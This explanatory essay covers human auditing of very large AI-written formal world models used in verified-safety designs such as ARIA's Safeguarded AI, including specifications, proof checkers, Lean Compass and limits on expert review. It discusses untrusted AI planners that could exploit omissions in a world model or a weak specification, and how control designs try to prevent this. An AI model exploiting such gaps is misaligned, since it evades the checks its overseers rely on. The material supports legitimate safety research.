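# Human auditing of very large machine-built formal world models

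## What a formal world model is and why people are asked to audit it

A formal world model is a mathematical description of the states some part of the world can be in and how one state leads to another. "Formal" means that every expression in the description has a single meaning under the rules of its language, so a computer can derive consequences from it without guessing what the author meant. Engineers write small models of this kind for aircraft controllers, and epidemiologists write them for the spread of disease.

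Since 2022 a group of AI safety researchers has proposed a much larger model, written mostly by AI systems, that would cover every way in which a powerful AI's plan might do harm. The plan would go ahead only with a mathematical proof that, in the model, the risk stays under an agreed limit. Because such a proof is only as reliable as the model, under the proposals people would audit the model, which means examining it until they have justified confidence in it, although no one person could read it all. Nobody has yet built and audited a world model of this size, so knowledge of the task comes from related work, such as code review, the refereeing of long proofs and the checking of risk models for nuclear plants.

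### The parts of the design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs, each of which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper's seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The world model serves to work out what may happen next if the AI does a certain thing now. In the paper's notation, with the sets written out as words, it is a function

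```
m : States × Actions → P( Δ( Observations × States ) )
```

Here Δ(…) stands for the probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the world's next state. The outer P means that the function returns a set of these distributions, whereas a simpler model would return only one.

Formal world models use credal sets because modellers often cannot justify any single probability. Suppose engineers know that home batteries fail in 1 to 10 per cent of power cuts, but have no reason to prefer any figure in that range. A credal set contains every distribution that fits the range, and a safety bound counts as proved only if it holds for the worst of them. Modellers can treat human behaviour similarly, by listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities and requiring the proof to hold in every case. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) notes that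 this helps with uncertainties modellers have identified but cannot assign a probability, but not with facts that nobody considered.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. It needs the world model because, without one, a proof can only relate an AI's inputs to its outputs. For example, such a proof can establish that a tiny change to a photograph never changes the label a classifier gives it, but it cannot establish anything about injuries the AI might cause.

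The verifier's job has two steps. The first is to produce a certificate, which is machine-checkable evidence that the AI system meets its specification relative to the world model. One common kind, the barrier certificate, is a function over states that is low wherever the system may start and high wherever harm occurs, with a proof that the system can never cross the threshold between them. In the second step, a proof checker accepts the certificate only if every step of the proof is valid. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, which may take enormous ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The design can therefore use a powerful but untrusted AI to search for proofs, because the checker rejects bad ones and people need to understand only the checker.

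### A specification, symbol by symbol

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, took up the design in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. In version 1 of its thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gave this example of a specification:

```
E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃ v : V.  Harmed(v)( WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) )
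                  ∧ ¬ Harmed(v)( WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) ) )  <  10⁻⁴
```

In words, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing is below one in ten thousand. The right-hand column below applies the symbols to an invented example, an AI that balances a regional power grid and may cut off districts to do so.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the grid |
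|---|---|---|
| ω ∼ Ω | one complete setting ω of everything the model leaves to chance, drawn from the distribution Ω | one day's weather, demand and equipment failures |
| E | the average over all such settings; for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0), this is the probability that it is true | the share of possible days on which the statement holds |
| ∃ v : V | there is at least one v in the collection V | at least one person in the region |
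| WorldModel(S ↦ AIController) | the model with the AI in its open slot S | the grid under the AI's control |
| WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing) | the same model with inaction in the slot | the grid when the AI sends no commands |
| Harmed(v)(…) | the formal definition of harm to v, applied to the course of events in the model | v suffers injury or death |
| ∧ ¬ | "and not" | harm under the AI, and no harm under inaction |
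| < 10⁻⁴ | less than 1 in 10,000 | the agreed limit |

The same ω appears on both sides, so the formula compares two versions of one day that differ only in what the AI does. The same v also appears on both sides, so the formula compares outcomes for the same person. If the AI's choice kills one patient and saves a hundred others, that day counts as a failure, because the one patient would have lived. A day with a million victims counts the same as a day with one, because "∃" requires only that there be at least one. The formula contains no time span, so whether the limit applies to a day or to ten years depends on how long a period the model covers.

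The formula's logical symbols are easy for an auditor to read, but the names WorldModel, Harmed, V, Ω and DoNothing are harder because each stands for definitions elsewhere, which in some cases run to a great many pages. Even DoNothing, which looks the simplest, can be defined in a way that undermines the specification, and an auditor could not see this from the formula alone. For example, a power grid that needs commands every few seconds will black out if its controller sends none. If the modellers define DoNothing as sending no commands, then nearly everyone the AI could harm would have come to harm anyway, and almost any plan meets the specification.

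### A proof about the model

Suppose the modellers described the grid's generators, its lines, and the injuries that fires and live cables cause, but left out people who depend on ventilators at home. One cold night the controller cuts power to a quiet district for six hours. Nobody is harmed in the model, the certificate is valid, and the checker rightly accepts it. People in the district die even though every component worked as its designers intended.

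Omissions like this are more dangerous than their rarity might suggest, because training steers the AI towards plans that perform well within the specification, and this model has no penalty for cutting off that district. Dalrymple had sketched the design in 2022, under his online name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. A commenter there noted that anything able to find a policy satisfying the theorem also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem.

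Dalrymple and colleagues' definition says the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. No proof checker can confirm that a model meets this condition, because the checker has only the model to work with and can't detect what it leaves out.

Small errors also matter, and the same paper gives a simple way to calculate their effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model over n steps, then people should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a million per step and a thousand steps, this is about 0.999. That leaves a doubt of one in a thousand, ten times the entire allowance in the ARIA formula. To keep model error alone within that allowance, ε would have to be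 about one in ten million. The proof doesn't help estimate ε, so people have to estimate it by examining the model and comparing it with the world.

There is an old objection that no formal model can prove anything about real effects, because the map is not the territory. davidad once pressed it against Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI, and later came to think that good enough maps are plausible, probably only with credal sets. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right to me as a reply to the charge of impossibility, but it shifts the burden onto the audit: an assumption on paper helps only if somebody competent reads it and can tell that it is false.</thinking>### Errors an auditor looks for

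The ways in which a model can mislead fall into five kinds, and the grid supplies an example of each.

- Wrong dynamics: the rule that leads from one state to the next is false. In the model the grid settles smoothly after a generator fails, while the real grid swings and knocks out a second generator.
- A wrong parameter: the rule is right and a number in it is wrong. The battery in a home ventilator lasts two hours, and the model has eight.
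- An unfaithful definition: a formal term does not match the thing it names. "Harmed" covers deaths during a power cut and misses the patient who dies of its effects a week later.
- A missing causal pathway: the world contains a route from the AI's action to harm, and the model does not. The forgotten ventilators are a case.
- A false assumption: the proof relies on a condition that does not hold. The modellers treat the failures of two substations as independent, although both stand on the same flood plain.

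An auditor can find a wrong parameter by comparing a line of the model with a data sheet, but can't find a missing pathway this way because the model has no line for it. Dalrymple also warns that in areas such as crime or social outcomes, even a fully transparent model can encode bias in both its free parameters and its overall structure in ways that are hard to spot.

Some errors do not reduce safety. If the modellers exaggerate the harm that the AI's actions cause, proofs become harder to find and some good plans fail, but the bound still holds. Being pessimistic throughout is not safe, however, because the ARIA formula counts harm against the AI only if inaction would have avoided it. If the modellers are too pessimistic about what happens under DoNothing, harm that the AI does cause is not counted. An auditor therefore has to know where a quantity appears in the specification before deciding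 which direction of error is safe.

### How the demand for human audit arose

In the 2022 post, AI services called "modellers" write the world model, drawing on human ideas. People do something closer to code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before accepting them. A version-control system tracks who has reviewed which piece, where reviewers defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. The plan depends on what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, developers can feasibly train a purely descriptive model that is broad and accurate enough to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that is also "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the way people understand existing science.

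A natural worry, raised in the comment thread, is that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad hoped that compact representations, code review and AI assistants would help. Another question in the thread was whether it would be better to build trust in AI without having people vet every change to a world model. davidad agreed that he would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous agents, but doubted that anyone would achieve this in time.

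Kolly and Segerie, in an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, write more bluntly that people would verify the model "line by line". AI systems would go through some two million scientific papers, only a handful of them crucial, and the model would span everything from quantum chemistry upwards. Dalrymple expected this to be one of the great scientific projects of history and to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later commenter found that comparison very implausible. To make review manageable, the model would grow through patches, small proposed changes that a single expert in the relevant field could fully understand. But the auditors would first have to learn the model's language, which may itself be difficult. The planned treatment of uncertainty draws on infra-Bayesianism, an elaborate theory related to credal sets, and Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people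 in the world fully understood the main series of texts on it.

By 2024 the audit had become a stated requirement. Dalrymple wrote that the models "must be audited by teams of humans" if they are to serve as the root of trust for certification, and concluded that the modelling language must suit human readers as well as formal methods. His workflow diagram includes human auditing and code review of all patches. He was willing to rely on advanced black-box AI to search for proofs, but wanted the model built with AI "copilots" at or near human level, supervised by experts. The two tasks differ because a machine can check a proof and catch errors, but if people trusted an AI to get the world model right without auditing it, they might as well trust its claim that the plan is safe.

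People are asked to audit the world model rather than the AI's own workings because a readable model of the world may be easier to make than a readable, capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this by analogy with chess, whose rules are far simpler than a policy that plays it well, but they leave it as an empirical question for each domain. Their scale of world models runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a proof that holds in all possible worlds). Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. AI-written models may reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending in part on how much auditing they receive.

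Dalrymple is now an adviser to the programme and Nora Ammann directs it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Version 2 of the programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), drops the original aim of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper", because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on such a scheme had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

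Human auditing remained part of the plan after the change. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must examine these with care. The hope is that a small human team can reliably steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis accepts that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. This is a considerable concession, because a consistent model can still omit something important, such as ventilators in a model of an epidemic.

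### Three meanings of "auditable"

People who call a model auditable may be using different standards. The strictest is whole-model understanding, where one person understands the entire model, as an engineer may understand a small controller. None of these proposals relies on that standard, and nobody could meet it for models as large as the ones proposed.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis sets a standard of distributed understanding, in which every part of the model is understood by somebody. Science as a whole works this way, and patches that one expert can follow would also make this possible. However, reviewers can miss problems in how the parts interact. Suppose an electrical engineer approves a module that allows two power cuts an hour apart, and a physician approves another that assumes every ventilator battery is full when a power cut begins. Each understands the module they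 reviewed, but neither was shown the case of a patient whose battery runs down in the first cut and who dies in the second.

Justified confidence requires only that people have good grounds for trusting the model. Ammann describes auditing this way, with tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Tests can supply some of the grounds, so part of the model might pass without anyone having read it closely. Even a page that no expert can follow may pass, though it would fail under distributed understanding. Justified confidence is the only one of the standards that obviously lets a few people keep up with a fleet of agents. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody must decide how much confidence the tests and readings justify, and the limit in the ARIA formula is one in ten thousand.

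## Whether an adequate model could be readable at all

The more a model has to contain, the harder it is for people to follow, even in pieces. Critics of the design think the model can't be both adequate and readable, because a model good enough to support safety proofs about a powerful AI would need to contain nearly everything the AI has learned, which nobody can read. Defenders answer that a safety proof needs much less, and that people can understand the part it needs.

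### Factoring through human understanding

davidad accepts that a useful neural network will always be larger than a person's understanding of it, and proposes a way around the problem. Write L for what AI systems have learned from data, H for what people understand, and W for the world. A capable AI normally acts on the world straight from what it has learned, which amounts to a map e from L to W. He wants that map to "factor", which means that it splits into two steps with human understanding in the middle:

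```
L  —f→  H  —g→  W
```

Step f translates learned knowledge into a model that people understand and drops whatever doesn't translate. Step g plans and acts using only that model. In his design, the system that searches for a plan gets information only from the formal world model.

Because the map is split this way, if two bodies of learned knowledge, l₁ and l₂, translate into the same readable model, f(l₁) = f(l₂), the system must act identically on both. If the AI modellers discover an obscure trick for manipulating voters and f leaves it out, the planner can't receive the trick from them, because its actions can't depend on a fact that f dropped. People vet the knowledge once, and machines then act on it at their own speed, without anyone approving each decision.

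davidad believes this is feasible for world models but not for policies, the rules by which an AI chooses its actions. His example is Go. As with chess, the rules are simple, but a policy cut down to what people could follow would play much worse than the best ones. He therefore leaves the policy opaque and relies on a model checker, a program that tests a property against the whole network, including the parts nobody can interpret. Kolly and Segerie report that the best verification methods handled about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, though for agents trained by reinforcement learning they still worked only in simple environments.

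People invented the rules of Go, so it makes sense that people can learn them. An adequate model of the world might not be so easy to understand, and davidad's case that it would be relies on the state of existing science. He expected the modelling to consist mostly of consolidating what scientists already understand, with some corrections where an AI could deduce that the best current theory must be wrong. His intuition was that few such corrections would be needed. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which is part of the planning step. If he is right, H already contains most of what a safety proof needs, and f discards little.

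That is most plausible for physics and chemistry. It is less plausible for facts that no science records, such as which homes in a district have a ventilator. Suppose an AI system has learned to predict this from electricity readings, using a formula with thousands of terms that no auditor can follow. Under factoring, the planner may not use the formula. The modellers can replace it with a cautious range, such as zero to five ventilators per district. The proof must then hold for the worst case in every district, which rules out any plan that cuts power to a district for longer than a ventilator's battery lasts. This keeps patients safe, but it makes the AI much less useful than one that could tell which districts have no ventilators.

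Even that protection is missing if the modellers never thought of ventilators. Factoring prevents an AI from exploiting facts that people don't know, but it also means those facts can't be used to protect anyone.

### The natural-abstractions hope

davidad also hopes that the best formal descriptions will turn out "shockingly compact", because of natural abstractions. The hypothesis is that certain concepts are features of the world rather than of the human mind, so that different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (roughly, the mathematical theory of reasoning and acting systems), states the idea more exactly in *Research Agenda* (September 2025). The low-level parts of a system are independent of one another given their high-level state. In symbols, with x₁ to xₙ for the parts and Λ for the high-level state:

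```
P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ)  =  P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)
```

The frequency of the alternating current on a power grid is roughly such a state. All the large generators turn in step with it, so an engineer can measure it at any one of them. Once the engineer knows the frequency, examining a generator in the north reveals little more about another in the south. A modeller can therefore describe much of the grid's behaviour with the frequency and a few other quantities, without including the individual shafts and coils.

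Under the same definition, high-level states keep only the information that many low-level parts share, so they omit details such as one patient's ventilator, which has almost no effect on the rest of the district. A specification that counts a single death as a failure needs those details, and a model that includes them for every home is no longer compact. Natural abstractions could shorten the model's laws and still leave a long inventory of the people and equipment that the laws apply to.

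### Names that may mislead

Even a compact model in logic and probability, whose variables all have plain English names, may be harder to understand than it looks. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such models are no more interpretable than neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

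Wentworth's example is a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics does not use these words, though they make the diagram look transparent. If they were replaced with random strings, the model would have the same content, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about. For Wentworth, interpretability means knowing what a model's internal quantities correspond to in the world, and a label is no evidence of that. He suggests that the success of deep learning may be lucky, because unnamed nodes give nobody false confidence.

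Auditors can be misled by unfaithful definitions, where a variable's name doesn't match what it holds. A reader will probably assume that a variable called VentilatorBatteryHours is the time a patient's battery lasts. If it actually holds the manufacturer's figure for a new battery, the model is dangerous even if every calculation that uses the variable is valid. AI modellers can also give any variable a sensible name, whether or not the definition fits it.

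Several commenters on the post replied that in practice names come with some way to check them. For example, "season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. One described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a bad detector, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in winter. Wentworth answered that he would not call it interpretable, because it doesn't reliably track trees. The commenter's sense of "interpretable" is more useful for an audit, because auditors need to find out how the model departs from the world, and they can see that from the line about green pixels.

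Wentworth accepted that his argument also applies to large handwritten programs. Their variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He added that the problem is much worse when a machine generates a system of the same size, as it would in most of these proposals.

Another commenter agreed with the post but found its title too strong because it ignores size. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 to do the same job, but nobody understands either model if the first has a trillion parameters and the second a quadrillion.

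Some large symbolic models already in use are far more interpretable than a learned network, though each may be too complex for any one person to understand. A commenter named the Unity game engine, which models physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. These were the best counterexamples in the discussion to the claim, also from the comments, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful.

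But people designed these models, choosing the concepts as they went, and each covers only a small part of the world. A game engine also needs only to look right to a player, while a model behind a safety proof has to withstand a search for plans that exploit its mistakes. A sceptic in the thread worried that a model at the level of a generally capable AI, with perhaps billions of nodes inferred from data, might be unreadable in any notation.

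### A world model compressed into code

Ruthenis wants machines to find the concepts and people to understand the result. The goal is a standalone world model (one with no agent attached) written in a symbolic language. Reading it should be like getting to know "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but much easier than making the discoveries.

The method is compression, in which a program searches for the shortest description that exactly reproduces a large and varied body of data. The program measures length in a language people already know, such as Python. Repetition adds length, so the shortest description should put whatever several low-level variables have in common into a higher-level variable. Doing the same at each level produces a hierarchy of abstractions.

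The danger is that Python suits the world badly, so that the shortest description begins by defining an alien language and then continues in it. Ruthenis replies that the definition also counts towards the length. Defining the language with a neural network would make the description very long, because it would have to list every parameter. The shortest definition should instead be a chain of definitions, each simple given the ones before it. A reader could start anywhere, trace the terms back to ordinary Python, and then work forward again.

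This argument gives good reason to expect that the model won't contain huge tables of unexplained numbers. It gives less reason to expect clear writing, since a short text can still be baffling. In code golf, a game where programmers compete to write the shortest program, the winning entries are often very hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this in the compressed model and thinks practical tinkering can reduce it. But to reward clarity over brevity, the search would need a measure of clarity, and compression was appealing because it didn't need one.

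Ruthenis cites human thought as evidence that simple steps are enough. People have small working memories, but they understand bodies through organs and cells, and economies through firms and markets. This shows that the parts of the world people have understood divide well, but it is harder to know whether the rest divides equally well.

The proposal is still a research plan. One of its three subproblems is to cut raw data into samples that share a structure, and Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about it. A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic inference of programs from examples, thought the plan would require a revolution in that field. They saw no advantage over existing work there, or even over Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge largely by hand.

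Another critic argued that computing power grows much faster than the supply of skilled people, so a project that depends on skilled work will lose to opaque models until AI can do the work itself. Ruthenis replied that machines would do everything except the final reading. The reading would not grow in proportion to the model, because the model would consist of clearly separated modules and people could go straight to the ones they cared about.

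That reply fits Ruthenis's goal of extracting particular knowledge from the model, such as how to enhance human intelligence. But an auditor can't read only the modules that interest them, because an error in any module the proof relies on can break the bound.

### How much of the world a proof needs

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic said that building a readable world model as smart as the AI was very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. A defender replied that the model doesn't have to be that smart, because it has to predict only the quantities that matter to the specification, over the range of outputs the AI may produce. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions,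 without modelling its users.

The critic was not persuaded, because a quantity that matters to safety can depend on almost anything along the way. The critic considered predicting only scientific papers, in lower case, just as hard as predicting all text, although it sounds like a much smaller task.

The bridge is a favourable case. Its engineers need only one assumption about the rest of the world, the magnitude of the earthquake, and nothing about the bridge can make that assumption false. An AI with wide powers of action, however, can change the conditions such assumptions depend on. The defender's more ambitious example, a detailed model of the human body, is somewhere in between. An AI that designs drugs could use it to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model yet, but it would need to cover little beyond the body.

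Computer security is a harder test. Suppose the specification requires only that a screen correctly shows which program is running on a machine. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked whether the world model would then have to contain every zero-day (a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's makers know about it). Nobody can list unknown flaws, so the alternative seemed to be proving that the machine has none, which would mean verifying all its software and hardware.

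The answer was that the model can be deliberately crude. It classes a limited set of actions as harmless and treats everything else as a possible attack, so during training the AI loses reward for any action outside that set. The proof then has to show only that a particular action is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. The questioner agreed that this was easier but did not foresee a method that could compete with ordinary software. The critic of Dalrymple and colleagues used the same example to argue that caution doesn't help much, because if the model can't distinguish an attack from safe code, the AI can never run any code.

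The case for a readable model is strongest where the AI's outputs are few and simple. If an AI that controls a power grid can send only forty switching commands, engineers can study what each one does to the equipment that receives it. If the operators ask the AI to write new control software, its output can be any program, and a model that could judge every program would need to be nearly as capable as the AI.

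The commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation who doubted the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider asked for worked examples of this sort. The commenter thought a provably safe robot factory was the minimum for usefulness but quite implausible, partly because computing with the model must also be practical. Kolly and Segerie had accepted that nobody can simulate even one room from the molecules up. They planned to model the world at several scales, using the laws of chemistry when a robot does a chemistry experiment and generally leaving them out otherwise. Auditors would then have to check the rule for when to include chemistry, because a rule written with laboratories in mind could leave it out when a grid battery catches fire.

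The same commenter wanted small prototypes early, expecting them to fail. Kolly and Segerie had suggested one in 2023, a toy version of Super Mario with credal-set uncertainty. One of them, reviewing the post about two years later, knew of no public version and called the lack of prototypes one of the main concerns. Somebody should have built the toy by then if it was simple, and it was worth knowing if it wasn't. According to a later comment, ARIA has invited proposals to try the scheme in a video game.

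### Length, difficulty and unfamiliar concepts

A formal text can be too long to read, too difficult, or written in concepts its readers don't have. Each of these obstacles needs a different remedy.

Length is the one obstacle for which there is some encouraging evidence. davidad's example is Google's codebase, which he said in 2022 had several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. No individual could review that much, but a large workforce can if the work divides well. He grants that a codebase is not exactly a formal property. People also wrote most of it, dividing it into manageable pieces and building it around things they already understood, such as users, files and payments. The example therefore suggests that length alone need not prevent review, but it is poor evidence about whether people could review a model whose concepts come from a machine.

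Adding readers does little to help when a model is hard to understand, because a thousand people who can't follow a page of infra-Bayesianism can't check it any better than one can. The remedies are a plainer formalism, good teaching, and tools that hide the hard mathematics. Kolly and Segerie cite AlgebraicJulia, software that tries to make category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, usable by non-mathematicians. The language they describe would badly need such tools, since it is meant to unify seven kinds of model, from differential equations to probabilistic logic programs. A physician checking one page on ventilators would otherwise have to deal with all of that mathematics.

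Unfamiliar concepts can be a problem even in a short and simple text. An AI might find that blackouts depend on a quantity no engineer has a name for, a particular combination of humidity, the age of the lines and the previous day's trading. The formula could be one line of easy arithmetic, but engineers would have no experience to judge it by. A chain of definitions like the one Ruthenis describes would explain what the quantity is. To learn whether it matters, engineers would have to work with it for some time and compare its predictions with real blackouts. Otherwise the modellers can discard it, as davidad's factoring requires, and use a wider range to allow for the omission. This loses little if the quantity only sharpens a forecast, but if it is the only warning of a blackout, the range may have to be so wide that hardly any plan passes.

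## What a proof checker leaves for people to read

Nobody has to follow the steps of a proof that a proof checker has accepted. People must still read the statement it proves and every definition that gives the statement its meaning. In mathematics, the statement and definitions are often a tiny fraction of the whole, but they would probably make up most of a world model.

The best evidence comes from Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs for a small checker to verify. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a simple example of an error the checker can't catch. Someone wants to formalise the equation 3/2 = 1.5 but forgets to specify the kind of number. Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which has a valid proof that the checker accepts. Real projects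 contain subtler errors of this sort. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 21 of 494 machine-translated statements unfaithful to their source papers, although Lean had accepted them all.

### How Lean Compass chooses what to read

Yanahama and Sannai's algorithm, Lean Compass, finds a theorem's review set, which consists of the definitions and assumptions that can still change what the theorem means. It relies on a difference between theorems and definitions. Every named item in Lean has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type is the kind of thing it defines, such as a number, and its value is the content, such as 8.

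1. The software builds a graph of the project, with a point for every named item and a link from each item to the others it mentions. Each link has a label for whether the mention occurs in the type or only in the value. The graph leaves out Lean's standard library and mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, because the algorithm takes both as correct.
2. Lean Compass deletes every link that arises only inside the proof of a theorem.
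3. It keeps the links from the statements of theorems, and the links from both parts of definitions.
4. Starting from the theorems an auditor has chosen, it follows the remaining links and collects everything it reaches. It then adds all the project's axioms, which are statements that the project assumes without proof.

Suppose the statement of a theorem called GridSafe mentions WorldModel and Harmed, and the definition of WorldModel mentions VentilatorBatteryHours, which is 8. The proof uses a barrier certificate and forty lemmas (smaller theorems proved along the way). Lean Compass leaves the barrier certificate and the lemmas out of what people read, because the checker would reject the proof if it relied on a false step. It keeps VentilatorBatteryHours, because changing 8 to 2 would change what GridSafe means, even though both values have the type "number".

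The paper's example comes from a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical description of continuous random movement. The main theorem establishes that a particular construction is a Brownian motion. An auditor who follows every link from that theorem reaches 227 items. Without the links that come from proofs, the auditor reaches only 14 and can ignore the other 213, or 93.8 per cent. Yanahama and Sannai ran the same comparison on selected theorems from six projects.

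| Project | Subject | Average reduction | One theorem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | prime numbers | 99% | 309 → 1 |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 → 5 |
| Brownian Motion | random movement | 94.4% | 227 → 14 |
| PhysLib | theoretical physics | 69.0% | 196 → 94 |
| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 25 → 16 |
| XMSS | digital signatures | 27.3% | 23 → 20 |

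How much a set shrinks depends on its proportion of theorems to definitions. Size does not explain the differences, since some of the largest sets shrink the most. The XMSS cryptography project consists mostly of definitions that build on other definitions, and Lean Compass has to keep those chains. In PhysLib, the reduction varies by theorem, from 37 to 96 per cent.

These figures count items, and nobody has yet measured how much reading time the algorithm saves. The 14 items left in the Brownian motion project could easily take longer to understand than 14 typical items from the 213 that an auditor can skip. The guarantee also covers only the chosen theorems. A skipped definition may be wrong, which will matter once somebody uses that definition in the statement of another theorem.

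### Why pruning would save less in a world model

Nobody has run Lean Compass on a large world model, so what follows is an inference from how the algorithm works. WorldModel is part of the statement in the ARIA formula, so its whole definition stays in the review set, including each rule for how the grid changes and each number in those rules. The review set excludes only the certificate and its supporting lemmas. A world model is therefore closer to the XMSS project than to the one on prime numbers.

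Pruning could remove a high percentage of the items and still leave people a lot to read. If a model has 50,000 definitions and the safety proof needs a million lemmas, pruning removes about 95 per cent of the items, but people still have to read all 50,000 definitions. A longer proof would raise the percentage without reducing that number.

In the project on prime numbers, people have only the theorem's statement left to read, partly because it uses only notions that mathlib already defines, such as primes and limits. People have used and checked those definitions for years. No comparably trusted library covers ventilators, flood plains or how people behave in a power cut, so an audit of the world model would have to include their definitions.

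Modellers can reduce what auditors must read by moving material out of definitions and into proofs. For example, a model of a power grid might use a fast program to calculate how power flows through the lines. Auditors must read the program if it is part of the model's definition, but not if the definition contains only the physical laws and a proof shows that the program's answers obey them. This works wherever something complicated follows from something simple. It doesn't work for measured facts, such as the life of a battery, which no proof can derive.

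Assumptions need special care because the checker accepts whatever follows from them. Suppose one axiom sets a ventilator battery's runtime at two hours and another sets it at eight. The axioms contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the grid is safe. Lean Compass shows the auditor both axioms, but the auditor may not notice the conflict if the axioms are thousands of pages apart.

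### Small files and scarce readers

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or large advances on, ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computation at list prices.

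Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much this left for people to read. The proofs total 20.6 MB and the statement files 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement for one of the ten results, a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi consider an afternoon's reading for the right person.

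It is hard to find someone qualified and willing to check the statements. The statement files import all of mathlib but define 218 terms of their own, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. The file on the closest vector problem, which matters to cryptography, contains its own definitions of a Turing machine and of the complexity class NP. Checking the statement of Connes's conjecture requires a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently and will spend days on another organisation's work. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, but its published records describe the Lean files as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed them. Kallel and El Louadi concede that people may also have read them.

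They expect this scarcity to get worse. Let g be the cost of producing one machine-checked result, a the expert hours needed to audit its statement, and H the expert hours available each month. Then:

```
results produced per month  ≤  budget / g
results audited per month   ≤  H / a
```

If a field has 80 expert hours a month and each audit takes 20, it can audit four results a month. AI lowers g, which raises the top line, but the bottom line still cannot exceed four. Machine checking also removes a benefit of reading proofs by hand. Someone who followed a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would often notice if the statement made no sense.

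Events since August support the claim about volume. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a single October release on 372 problems. The claim that *a* will not fall is weaker. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians were racing to simplify one of the October proofs, about Landau-Siegel zeros. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, got it down to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, starts by asking an AI to explain the main ideas and then fills in the details himself.

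So AI can reduce the work of expert reading, at least for proofs. But Landau-Siegel zeros had occupied number theorists for decades, and many wanted to understand the answer. An auditor of a world model would mostly face material that no one is eager to read, such as the failure rates of electrical transformers in one region, and errors there could also invalidate the safety bound. H could grow too if more experts learned Lean. Kallel and El Louadi assume H is fixed only for a period of years.

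### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians use structures called groups to study symmetry, and from each group they can build an object called its von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that for a certain class of infinite groups, this algebra determines the group. Groups in the class must have a feature called property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes. The second condition roughly means that every element except the identity has infinitely many counterparts elsewhere in the group. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing infinitely many different groups in the class that share one algebra.

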